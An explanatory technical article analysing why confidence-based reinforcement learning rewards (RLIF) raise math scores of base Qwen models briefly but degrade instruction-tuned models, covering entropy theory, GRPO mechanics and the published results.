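# Why internal-feedback rewards help base models but degrade instruction-tuned models

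## Base models, tuned models and rewards drawn from a model's own confidence

Reinforcement learning from internal feedback (RLIF) trains a language model without correct answers. It calculates rewards from the model's own output probabilities, so responses the model produced with more confidence get higher rewards. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this raises the mathematics scores of base models, which have only been pretrained, for about the first 20 updates. After that the scores usually fall, sometimes to below their starting level. By the first check, the instruction-tuned model in the study scored lower than before training on two of the three tests. The abstract describes the result for instruction-tuned models as "little improvement", while the introduction describes it as degradation, which fits the scores better.

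### What a language model outputs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, called the next-token distribution. A program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It can pick by sampling, which means choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities, or by greedy decoding, which means always taking the most probable token. Reinforcement learning needs sampling during training because it compares different responses to the same question, whereas Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding for their main tests.

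In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is its parameters. The probability of a response $y$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. In this literature, "confidence" means only that the model has concentrated its probability on few tokens.

### Base, instruction-tuned and RL-trained models

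Pretraining produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) explain that a base model is good at continuing text of the kind it trained on, which is different from following a request. It may respond to a question with an answer or with another question, since both are plausible continuations.

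Developers turn a base model into an instruction-tuned model by training it on written examples of requests with good responses. They often add reinforcement learning, with rewards from a second model fitted to human preferences. Here, an "RL-trained model" means one trained by reinforcement learning with a labelled reward, which is one point if the final answer matches a known correct answer and zero otherwise. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model released in early 2025, made it popular by showing that it could be applied directly to a base model. The categories overlap because training for many instruction-tuned models includes some reinforcement learning.

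In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, the plain name belongs to the base model and the tuned version carries the suffix "Instruct", but in Qwen3 the plain name belongs to a tuned model. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a post-training step in which the smaller models learn from the larger ones. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters got both their "thinking" and "non-thinking" modes that way. Zhang and colleagues list Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B among their base models. If they used the models released under those plain names, two of their four "base" models had already had extensive tuning. The sample responses in their appendix also suggest this, since Qwen3-1.7B produces thousands of tokens of reasoning and rechecking on a single problem before any RLIF. The clean comparison in the study is therefore between Qwen2.5-3B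 and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

### Policy entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the negative of the sum of each probability times its logarithm, and natural logarithms give it in units called nats. If a vocabulary has four tokens with probabilities 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, the entropy is 0.94 nats. If the most likely token's probability rises to 0.91 and the others fall to 0.03 each, the entropy falls to 0.40. The maximum is 1.39, when all four tokens are equally likely, and the minimum is zero, when one token is certain.

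Policy entropy is the average of this quantity over every position in the responses that the model itself generates for a set of questions $\mathcal{D}$:

$$h_t=-\sum_{j\in V}p_t(j)\log p_t(j),\qquad H(\pi_\theta,\mathcal{D})=\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{h_1+h_2+\dots+h_{|y|}}{|y|}\right]$$

Here $h_t$ is the entropy at position $t$, $|y|$ is the length of the response, $V$ is the vocabulary, and $p_t(j)=\pi_\theta(j\mid x,y_{<t})$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $t$, where $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. Because policy entropy is an average over positions, it can fall because the model becomes slightly surer everywhere or because it loses a few points where its reasoning could really have branched. For example, a ten-token response with nine certain tokens and one position at 0.94 nats has an average of only 0.09.

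### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Zhang and colleagues trained their models with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which came out of the DeepSeekMath project in 2024. Older methods trained a second network to predict how good a response ought to be. GRPO compares each response with its siblings instead:

1. Sample a group of $G$ responses to the same question.
2. Give each response $i$ a reward $r_i$.
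3. Subtract the group's mean reward.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

5. Change the parameters so that every token in a response with a positive advantage becomes more likely in its context, and every token in a response with a negative advantage less likely.

Two mechanisms limit how far the last step changes the model. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability far in one update, and a penalty, weighted by a coefficient $\beta$, grows as the model drifts from a frozen reference copy. *No Free Lunch* sets $\beta$ to 0.005. Each update, or training step, covers 128 problems with eight responses each, so twenty steps cover 2,560 problems, about a third of the training set.

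Moving from labelled rewards to RLIF requires changing only the second item on the list, but it also affects which groups produce a learning signal. With labelled rewards, a group whose answers are all right or all wrong has no spread, so it produces no signal. Confidence scores almost never tie, so almost every group produces one. Suppose four responses score 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.7. Their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Scores of 1.40, 1.41, 1.42 and 1.45 would give exactly the same advantages, although they barely differ. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that, in general, dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions whose rewards vary little. In RLIF, the normalized learning signal therefore does not fade just because a model's responses have become uniformly confident.

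### Three ways of scoring confidence

The three rewards in *No Free Lunch* are all averages over the positions in a response. Self-certainty comes from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, who took the measure from earlier work on picking the best of several answers. It is the divergence between a uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token the same probability, and the model's own distribution:

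$$r_{\text{self-certainty}}=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)=-\frac{1}{|y||V|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\sum_{j\in V}\log\big(|V|\,\pi_\theta(j\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Every token counts equally in this sum, including the thousands the model would almost never choose. The reward is high when the model assigns most tokens in the vocabulary a probability very close to zero.

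The negative token-level entropy is the entropy defined above, with its sign changed:

$$r_{\text{token-entropy}}=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

It is high when the distribution at each position was concentrated on few tokens, whichever of them the sampler then drew. What the length-normalized log-probability measures is the draw itself:

$$r_{\text{traj-entropy}}=\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

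The reward that Zhang and colleagues call trajectory-level entropy favours responses made of tokens to which the model assigned high probability. Its expected value at any single position is exactly the negative entropy, so it can serve as a noisier estimate of that quantity.

A four-token vocabulary is enough to show that the scores can disagree:

| Next-token probabilities | Negative entropy | Self-certainty | Log-probability if the first token comes up | Log-probability if the second comes up |
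|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | −0.94 | 0.43 | −0.36 | −2.30 |
| 0.70, 0.28, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.70 | 1.32 | −0.36 | −1.27 |
| 0.91, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 | −0.40 | 1.27 | −0.09 | −3.51 |

The bottom row is the most confident by entropy, but the middle row is the most confident by self-certainty, since two of its tokens are still plausible and the other two are nearly ruled out. Zhang and colleagues argue that all three rewards nonetheless lower policy entropy during training, and describe them as partially equivalent.

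Response length also affects the reward. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines both entropy rewards as sums over tokens, so each extra token either lowers the reward or leaves it unchanged. This by itself favours short responses. Dividing by the response length $|y|$ removes that direct penalty, but the model can still raise its average by writing more predictable text.

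None of these formulas uses the correct answer. They rely on the assumption, stated by Agarwal and colleagues, that a reasonably capable model is more likely to be correct when it is confident. Agarwal and colleagues also report where this assumption failed. Entropy minimization did not improve performance on a task about individual people's values, and on mathematics it helped Llama-3.1-8B less than Qwen2.5, possibly because Llama was weaker at mathematics to begin with.

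### The papers of spring 2025

The first of these papers, *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, came in April 2025 from Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), a different team from that of *No Free Lunch*. Their method, EMPO, samples a group of responses, clusters them by meaning and rewards each one with the share of the group that falls in its cluster, so if four responses out of seven agree, each of the four receives 4/7. This lowers "semantic entropy", the spread over meanings. The team was already concerned that a model might settle on a popular wrong answer, so they dropped questions on which the spread was very high or very low. In May, Agarwal and colleagues used token probabilities instead, both in rewards and in a direct loss, which lowers entropy by ordinary gradient descent and needs no reward. They stopped their reinforcement-learning runs early, at a point chosen on validation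 data. Later that month, Zhao and colleagues introduced the name RLIF and a method called Intuitor, which uses self-certainty as the reward in GRPO. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, then reduced training to a direct loss, a single problem and ten steps. They call the problem unlabelled, and the training uses no label, but they picked the problem by how much the model's accuracy varied across samples, which can't be measured without a correct answer. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced RENT, which uses negative token entropy as its reward. They reported gains on models that were all instruction-tuned, which is hard to reconcile with *No Free Lunch*, which followed in June and compared the three token-probability rewards side by side. The debate has continued since. Zhao and colleagues presented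 Intuitor at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, and in October of that year *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) still treated it as an open question whether optimizing mean self-certainty leads to sustained improvement.

### The tests and the two explanations

Nearly all of this work measures success in school and competition mathematics. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems, 1,319 of them reserved for testing. MATH holds 12,500 competition problems in seven categories; 7,500 form the training set that Zhang and colleagues used, and MATH500 is a sample of 500 from the rest. The AIME, an American competition for the top scorers on an earlier contest, is much harder. It has two 15-question exams each year, so one problem moves the score on a set of 30 by more than three points, and small changes mean little. Zhang and colleagues chose the 2025 exams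 because, they say, none of their models had seen them in pretraining. They prompt the models to put the final answer in a marked box, and cap responses at 3,072 tokens for GSM8K and MATH500 and 20,480 for AIME. A model can therefore get the right number and still lose the point by leaving out the box or reaching the cap before writing it.

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for their results. One is that instruction-tuned models start with low policy entropy, so a reward that works by lowering entropy has little useful uncertainty left to remove. The other is that training suppresses transitional words such as "wait", "but" and "check", which at first keeps responses within the length limit but later removes the rechecking that might have caught a mistake.

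The entropy explanation covers which models gain, while the one about words concerns when a gain turns into a loss. If low starting entropy were the only factor, a tuned model's scores would stay flat. They fell, so something else must have caused the drop.

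## Theory: what these rewards do to a model's output distribution

Both explanations in *No Free Lunch* rest on the claim that training on confidence lowers policy entropy. Zhang and colleagues support this claim with a lemma about how a small update changes entropy and one proposition for each of their three rewards. The lemma holds under its assumptions. The propositions establish less than their wording suggests, because two of the proofs rely on an update that GRPO does not make.

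### The entropy-covariance lemma

The lemma assumes a tabular softmax policy. For every state $s$, meaning the question plus the tokens so far, such a policy stores a separate row of numbers $\theta_{s,a}$, one for each possible next token $a$. These numbers are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the row. Changing one row leaves all the others alone. Under that assumption, the change in entropy from update $k$ to update $k+1$ is approximately

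$$H(\pi^{k+1})-H(\pi^{k})\approx-\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi^{k}(\cdot\mid s)}\big(\log\pi^{k}(a\mid s),\;\theta^{k+1}_{s,a}-\theta^{k}_{s,a}\big)$$

Entropy falls when the update raises the logits of tokens that were already likely, and rises when it favours unlikely tokens. Zhang and colleagues credit this result to a 2025 post by Liu and to *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, which also proposes an empirical formula linking entropy to performance.

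The proof starts with a single logit. Raising it slightly changes the entropy of its row by $-\pi(a)\,(\log\pi(a)+H)$ per unit. The average of $\log\pi$ is $-H$, so adding these contributions over all tokens gives the covariance. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) shows from the same expression that rewarding one token lowers entropy only if the token's probability is above $e^{-H}$. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.41, so raising the logit of the 0.3 token increases entropy. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives a similar expression with a second term for the other logits, which an ordinary policy-gradient step also changes.

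The lemma has two limits that matter later. It is a first-order approximation, so it is accurate only for small steps. It also averages over the states the old policy visited, so it leaves out any change in which states the model visits after the update.

### Three rewards and three proofs

For token entropy, Zhang and colleagues observe that the expected reward equals the negative of policy entropy, so maximizing the reward minimizes the entropy. This result doesn't assume a tabular policy. It describes the best possible policy but doesn't show that each training update moves towards it.

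The proof for the log-probability reward assumes natural policy gradient, which measures the size of an update by how far it moves the output distribution. For a tabular policy, this method changes each logit by $\eta A$, the step size times the advantage. Here the advantage is the log-probability, up to a constant, so the covariance in the lemma becomes the variance of the log-probability. Entropy falls because a variance can't be negative.

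That argument is complete for a single token or for responses of equal length. Zhang and colleagues apply it to whole responses and divide the reward by length, so the positive correlation they assume can fail. Suppose a model gives a one-token response with probability 0.4 and six ten-token responses with probability 0.1 each, where each response starts with a different token and every later token is certain. The short response is the most probable, but its average log-probability is −0.92, against −0.23 for the long ones. Training therefore favours the long responses, and entropy over responses rises from 1.75 nats to 1.95 when all seven are equally likely. Policy entropy, averaged over positions, meanwhile falls from 0.80 to 0.44, because most positions in the long responses are certain. The conclusion therefore holds for policy entropy in this case, but the proof is about entropy over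 responses.

For self-certainty, the proof takes the derivative of the reward with respect to each logit, which is $\pi(a)-1/|V|$, and assumes that training moves the logit by $\eta$ times that amount. This raises the logit of every token above the uniform probability and lowers the logit of every token below it. Log-probability increases with probability, so the covariance is positive and entropy falls. The algebra is correct for gradient ascent directly on self-certainty, but GRPO computes the reward first and then treats it as a constant for each response.

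The difference is clearest in the proof's own setting, where the model makes a single choice from one distribution. Self-certainty depends on that distribution and not on which token is sampled, so every response in the group gets the same reward. All the advantages are zero and GRPO changes nothing, although the proof predicts that entropy will fall. The same happens when token entropy is the reward.

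### Which part of the gradient GRPO follows

The rest of this analysis is a derivation from the published formulas, not a result that Zhang and colleagues state. When a reward $r_\theta(y)$ depends on the parameters, the exact gradient of its expected value has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r_\theta(y)]=\mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(y)\big]$$

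The first part makes high-reward responses more likely, and the second changes the reward a given response gets. Reinforcement learning with a fixed reward uses only the first part.

Agarwal and colleagues list the gradients of their direct loss and their two entropy rewards side by side, and note that they optimize the same quantity differently. With $h_t$ for the entropy at position $t$, and rewards summed over tokens as in their paper, the three fit together like this:

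| Training method | Direction for one response | Share of the exact gradient for lowering entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct entropy loss | $-\sum_t\nabla h_t$ | The part that sharpens the distribution at each visited position |
| Token-entropy reward | $-\big(\sum_t h_t\big)\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ | The part that changes which positions the model visits |
| Log-probability reward | $\log\pi(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ | All of it, on average |

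The log-probability reward gives the full gradient because the term it omits, the average of $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$, is zero. If the reward is divided by response length, as Zhang and colleagues do, the omitted term is no longer zero unless all responses are equally long. The direct loss follows one part of the gradient and the token-entropy reward follows the other, so evidence about one method is weak evidence about the other.

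A closer look at single positions shows what the token-entropy and self-certainty rewards can teach. Let $c_s$ be the model's confidence at position $s$, by either measure. It depends only on the tokens before $s$. If $s\le t$, its value is therefore already settled when the model draws token $y_t$, and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c_s\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big]=0$$

On average, these rewards change a token's probability only through the token's effect on later confidence or response length. The last token of a fixed-length response affects neither, so its probability doesn't change on average. The rewards can favour openings that lead to confident continuations, but they can't directly reward the model for being confident when it chooses a token.

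Suppose a question has two possible openings, A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. After A, the next token has two options with probabilities 0.98 and 0.02. After B, the next token is practically certain. The token-entropy reward favours B, since it is −0.21 for responses that start with A and −0.16 for those that start with B. In a group of eight with a single B response, GRPO turns that gap into advantages of 2.65 for B and −0.38 for each of the others. As B's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5, policy entropy rises from 0.21 to 0.37 nats, and it approaches zero only as B's probability approaches 1. Self-certainty also favours B. The log-probability reward favours A, because the most likely response starting with A has an average log-probability of −0.06, compared with −1.15 for the response starting with B.

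This constructed case doesn't show that real training behaves this way. Zhang and colleagues plot policy entropy for all three rewards and find that it falls steadily, with average reward following nearly the same trend. The two trends agree by definition for token entropy. For the other two rewards, the agreement is empirical evidence for their description of the rewards as partially equivalent. Under any of these rewards, a model can lower its entropy by shifting toward more predictable text, which the proofs don't describe.

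### How quickly entropy falls when it is already low

If instruction-tuned models fail to gain because their entropy is low, one might expect a confidence reward to have little effect on them. The lemma gives a way to check this for the log-probability reward. At a single position, natural policy gradient lowers entropy by the step size times the variance of the log-probability. Ordinary policy gradient moves each logit by $\eta\,\pi(a)A$ instead, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves, and the extra factor of $\pi(a)$ makes a considerable difference. The two expressions are

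$$\Delta H_{\text{natural}}\approx-\eta\sum_a\pi(a)\,(\log\pi(a)+H)^2,\qquad \Delta H_{\text{ordinary}}\approx-\eta\sum_a\pi(a)^2\,(\log\pi(a)+H)^2$$

For three distributions over three tokens, they give:

| Probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Fall per unit of step size, natural gradient | Fall per unit of step size, ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.082 |
| 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.043 |
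| 0.999, 0.0009, 0.0001 | 0.008 | 0.053 | 0.00009 |

Under the assumption Zhang and colleagues make, the distribution with a quarter of the entropy loses entropy almost twice as fast, because its unlikely tokens have log-probabilities far from the average and so add a lot of variance even though the model rarely picks them. Under ordinary policy gradient the order reverses, but entropy in the middle row still falls faster relative to what remains, by about 19% per unit of step size against 9% in the top row. The update becomes negligible only when the model is nearly certain, and even then the natural-gradient update shrinks slowly.

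GRPO's division by the standard deviation pushes further in this direction. With very large groups, the values in the natural-gradient column would become 0.56, 0.76 and 0.23.

So low entropy doesn't by itself protect a model from this reward. A tuned model with low average entropy may also have a minority of positions where it is as uncertain as the base model ever is, and most of the reward's effect would be at those positions. The lemma doesn't account for whether the remaining uncertainty is useful.

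### Real optimizers and shared parameters

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, checked the lemma against training runs. They ran GRPO with labelled rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B under five settings and recorded the natural-gradient and ordinary versions of the covariance, along with the change in entropy at each step. The rank correlations between the covariances and the entropy change were generally small. They suggest this is because the derivation assumes plain gradient descent, whereas developers train language models with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step using the history of its gradients. They didn't test that explanation on its own, and measurement noise could also contribute. Either way, the covariance is a poor predictor of how much entropy a given step of a real run will remove.

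Clipping, which none of the three propositions includes, also changes entropy, whatever the reward. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that removing the upper limit on probability changes raised entropy during mathematics training, and removing the lower limit reduced it. When Jin and colleagues loosened the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28, entropy stopped collapsing and increased.

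The tabular assumption is probably the larger omission. A real model uses the same parameters for every question, so an update made for one changes its responses to others. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, built a model of this effect to explain a finding by He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*: training without labels was stable on 128 problems or fewer, but on 512 or more the model's self-assigned reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Ding's analysis covers majority voting, which rewards a response for agreeing with the most common answer in its group. Each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, and a logit $z_i$ for the preference between them. The logit combines a part specific to the problem with a direction shared by all of them, and on average it moves as

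$$\dot z_i=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

where $F$ is the push towards the problem's own majority answer, $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all problems, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared direction. The first term shrinks as the training set grows and the second doesn't. With many problems, a small accidental bias towards one answer therefore has time to grow before the individual problems settle, and in the end the model gives the same answer to everything. With three samples per problem, the bias grows only while the problems are undecided, meaning that the preferred answer has a probability below about 0.79.

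In Ding's simulations, models that started above that level never collapsed. In a small Transformer, collapse became more common with larger training sets and with higher entropy in the starting model. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct lost accuracy, even though these results suggest that a confident, instruction-tuned model should be safer. The comparison is loose, because Ding studies confidence in final answers under majority voting, while Zhang and colleagues reward confidence token by token. Ding also warns that a confident start doesn't guarantee stability in a network whose shared directions change during training. The general point that updates made for one question can damage the response to another still applies, though a table of independent rows can't represent this effect.

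### Entropy, accuracy and greedy decoding

The theory so far doesn't consider whether the model's answers are correct, so it can't predict accuracy. He et al. address this in a later theory that covers majority voting as well as confidence rewards. They argue that all such rewards sharpen the model's initial distribution, which helps where the model's initial preference is correct and hurts where it is wrong. If a model gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 40%, full sharpening raises its accuracy on that question to 100%. If it gives the right answer only 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, full sharpening lowers its accuracy to zero.

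Entropy alone is a poor guide to which of these is happening. In the labelled-reward runs of Jin and colleagues, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy was 0.09 on MATH500 and −0.89 on a coding benchmark. When they held entropy near its starting level, accuracy on the 2024 AIME still rose and surpassed that of the run in which entropy collapsed. Training also raised the probability of both correct and incorrect responses and narrowed the gap between them, more so when they deliberately lowered entropy. This is worrying for RLIF because a confidence reward is useful only while that gap exists. However, all the runs used labelled rewards, so they do not show how fast the gap would shrink under RLIF.

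Zhang and colleagues scored their models with greedy decoding, which picks the top token whether its probability is 0.4 or 0.99. Agarwal and colleagues prove that lowering entropy directly on the logits doesn't change which token is most likely. The update to each logit is proportional to $\pi(a)(\log\pi(a)+H)$, which is largest for the most likely token. Their inference-time method adjusts logits this way, so they follow it with sampling, because greedy decoding would return the same text as before.

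Pure sharpening at each position would therefore leave every greedy score in *No Free Lunch* unchanged. Greedy scores would not show the improvement in the example of 60% and 40% either, because greedy decoding already gave the right answer. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports a result consistent with this. A labelled-reward method called GTPO drove training entropy close to zero early on, and the 3 and 7 billion parameter models still scored 61.0% and 71.0% respectively on MATH500 with greedy decoding.

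Zhang and colleagues' scores rose and then fell, so training must have changed which token was most probable at some positions. Rewards on whole responses can do this. In the example with two openings, greedy decoding switches from A to B once B's probability passes 0.5, and every later token then follows from a different opening. The log-probability reward can also cause a switch. Suppose opening A has probability 0.6 and splits evenly into two continuations, while B has probability 0.4 and only one continuation. The most probable single response then goes through B, at 0.4, compared with 0.3 for each response through A. Sharpening over whole responses eventually makes B the preferred opening. Updates from other questions may also change the top token. The fall in entropy does not determine whether the new top token is better than the old one in any of these cases.

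## The 2025 training comparison of base and instruction-tuned models

The theory doesn't predict accuracy, so the evidence that confidence rewards help base models and harm tuned ones has to come from test scores. Zhang and colleagues trained five Qwen models, none larger than 4 billion parameters, with each of their three rewards. They describe four as base models: Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The fifth is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

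All fifteen runs used the same training setup, with 7,500 MATH problems, 128 problems per update, eight responses per problem and a drift penalty weighted at 0.005. Base and instruction-tuned models also received the same prompt. The published scores are from before training and from steps 20, 40, 60 and 80. Eighty steps cover 10,240 problems, or about 1.4 passes through the training set. The second pass starts at about step 58, so repeated problems can't explain a decline that begins earlier.

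### The Qwen2.5 pair

With self-certainty as the reward, the two versions of Qwen2.5-3B answered these percentages of problems correctly:

| Test | Model | Step 0 | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-3B | 64.9 | 77.8 | 75.6 | 70.1 | 67.0 |
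| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 86.0 | 82.1 | 80.2 | 75.0 | 74.5 |

By step 20, the base model had gained 5.9 points on MATH500 and 12.9 on GSM8K, while the instruction-tuned model had lost 1.5 and 3.9. Further training harmed both models. Between steps 20 and 80, the base model lost 12.9 points on MATH500 and 10.8 on GSM8K, while the instruction-tuned model lost 12.5 and 7.6. The contrast between them therefore comes almost entirely from the first 20 steps, and an explanation needs to show why the base model had room to improve at first.

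The base model's gain also looks smaller next to the alternatives. At its peak, the base model was 5.3 points below the untouched Instruct model on MATH500 and 8.2 points below on GSM8K. Even after 40 harmful updates, the Instruct model scored higher on both tests than the base model ever did. Putting four solved examples before each question, without further training, works about as well on GSM8K. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists a score of 79.1% for Qwen2.5-3B with this method. The result doesn't extend to the harder problems in MATH, where the same method scores only 42.6%.

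In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues also claim that the early gains match or surpass those from labelled rewards, but their result tables contain no run with a labelled reward. The closest comparison is from Zhao and colleagues, who trained the same base model on the same 7,500 problems, with 128 problems per update, seven responses instead of eight and the same drift penalty. Before this training, the model scored 54.4% on MATH500 and 67.3% on GSM8K. Self-certainty raised these scores to 61.2% and 79.2%, and a labelled reward raised them to 63.6% and 82.6%. These results are good independent support for the early gain, which is similar in size in both studies, but self-certainty did slightly worse than labelled rewards on mathematics.

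The two studies agree less about what happens next. Zhao and colleagues report that MATH500 accuracy rose quickly and then plateaued, whereas in the run by Zhang and colleagues nearly all of the gain had disappeared by step 40. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, could account for some of this difference. Zhao and colleagues used $3\times10^{-5}$ for their mathematics runs, but Zhang and colleagues don't report theirs, so their "20 steps" may not transfer to other setups.

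### Collapsed runs and the other two rewards

Qwen2.5-3B completed all 80 steps only with the self-certainty reward. With the log-probability reward, training collapsed before the first check, so there is no score. With token entropy, the model reached 54.0% on MATH500 and 77.1% on GSM8K at step 20 and collapsed before step 40. Zhang and colleagues use "collapse" for runs in which gradients became extremely large and responses suddenly became much shorter.

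The Instruct model lasted longer under both of these rewards:

| Reward for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Test | Step 0 | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | MATH500 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 49.4 | collapsed |
| Log-probability | GSM8K | 86.0 | 73.2 | 76.6 | 69.9 | collapsed |
| Token entropy | MATH500 | 63.6 | 61.9 | 52.4 | collapsed | collapsed |
| Token entropy | GSM8K | 86.0 | 81.6 | 77.3 | collapsed | collapsed |

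Tuning appears to have helped only in this respect. This fits Ding's finding that models that start out confident are less prone to collapse, although Ding studied a different kind of collapse. With one run per setting, the result could also be luck.

Across the three rewards, the Instruct model was scored 18 times on MATH500 and GSM8K after training began, and every score was below its starting score. The evidence that the base model improved comes from the self-certainty run and a single checkpoint of the token-entropy run. The log-probability run provides no evidence of a gain.

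### How much of this could be noise

Zhang and colleagues report one score per setting and no error bars. A rough error estimate is still possible if one treats the test problems as a random sample. For two scores $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ problems, the standard error of the difference is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

The standard error of the difference between two scores is roughly 3 points on MATH500. The Instruct model's loss of 1.5 points at step 20 is well within that error, and the base model's gain of 5.9 points is a little under two standard errors. GSM8K has more problems, so its standard error is smaller. The base model's gain there is about seven standard errors, and the Instruct model's first loss is nearly three. By step 80 the Instruct model had lost 14.0 points on MATH500 and 11.5 on GSM8K, which sampling of test problems can't plausibly explain. The formula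 treats the two scores as independent, but both come from the same problems, so the real error is probably smaller.

The later MATH500 tests seem to have left out four problems. The Instruct model's starting score of 63.6% fits 318 correct answers out of 500, but its score of 62.1% at step 20 fits 308 out of 496 and no whole number out of 500. Depending on how the model would have done on the four missing problems, its score fell by between 1.2 and 2.0 points by step 20, so the omission changes little.

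Variation between training runs is a bigger worry, because the study doesn't measure it. A second run with different random samples might peak higher, peak later or collapse. The published scores are also 20 steps apart, so the base model's real peak could be anywhere between the start and step 40, and the Instruct model could have improved for ten steps before it got worse.

The comparison also includes only one Instruct model. It differs from its base model in starting accuracy and how reliably it follows the requested answer format, as well as in entropy, and any of these differences could determine whether training improves it. Zhang and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of entropy by blending the two models' weights, but they used the same pair.

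### The Qwen3 models and their labels

Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B provide six of the twelve runs on supposed base models. Their MATH500 scores were:

| Model | Reward | Step 0 | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Self-certainty | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Log-probability | 58.7 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Token entropy | 58.7 | 72.0 | 74.8 | 72.2 | 70.2 |
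| Qwen3-4B | Self-certainty | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Log-probability | 59.1 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 61.3 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Token entropy | 59.1 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 79.8 | 78.8 |

These runs don't fit the general pattern Zhang and colleagues describe. On MATH500, only one of the six runs has its best score at step 20. Four peak at step 40 or 60, and Qwen3-4B with self-certainty declines from the start, much as the Instruct model did. At step 80, Qwen3-4B scores 26.6 points higher with token entropy than with self-certainty, which is hard to reconcile with calling the rewards partially equivalent, at least for accuracy. On GSM8K, where both models started above 83%, all six runs gained between 0.9 and 3.4 points by step 20.

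The Qwen team's own pages confirm that these plain names belong to tuned models. Qwen gives the training stage as "Pretraining & Post-training" on the model card for Qwen3-4B, but only "Pretraining" on the card for Qwen3-4B-Base. Qwen also released a separate model called Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The Qwen release post likewise pairs "post-trained" models with pretrained counterparts whose names end in "-Base". Interconnects' *Qwen 3* (2025), an outside newsletter article, also counts "6 instruct models along with their base versions".

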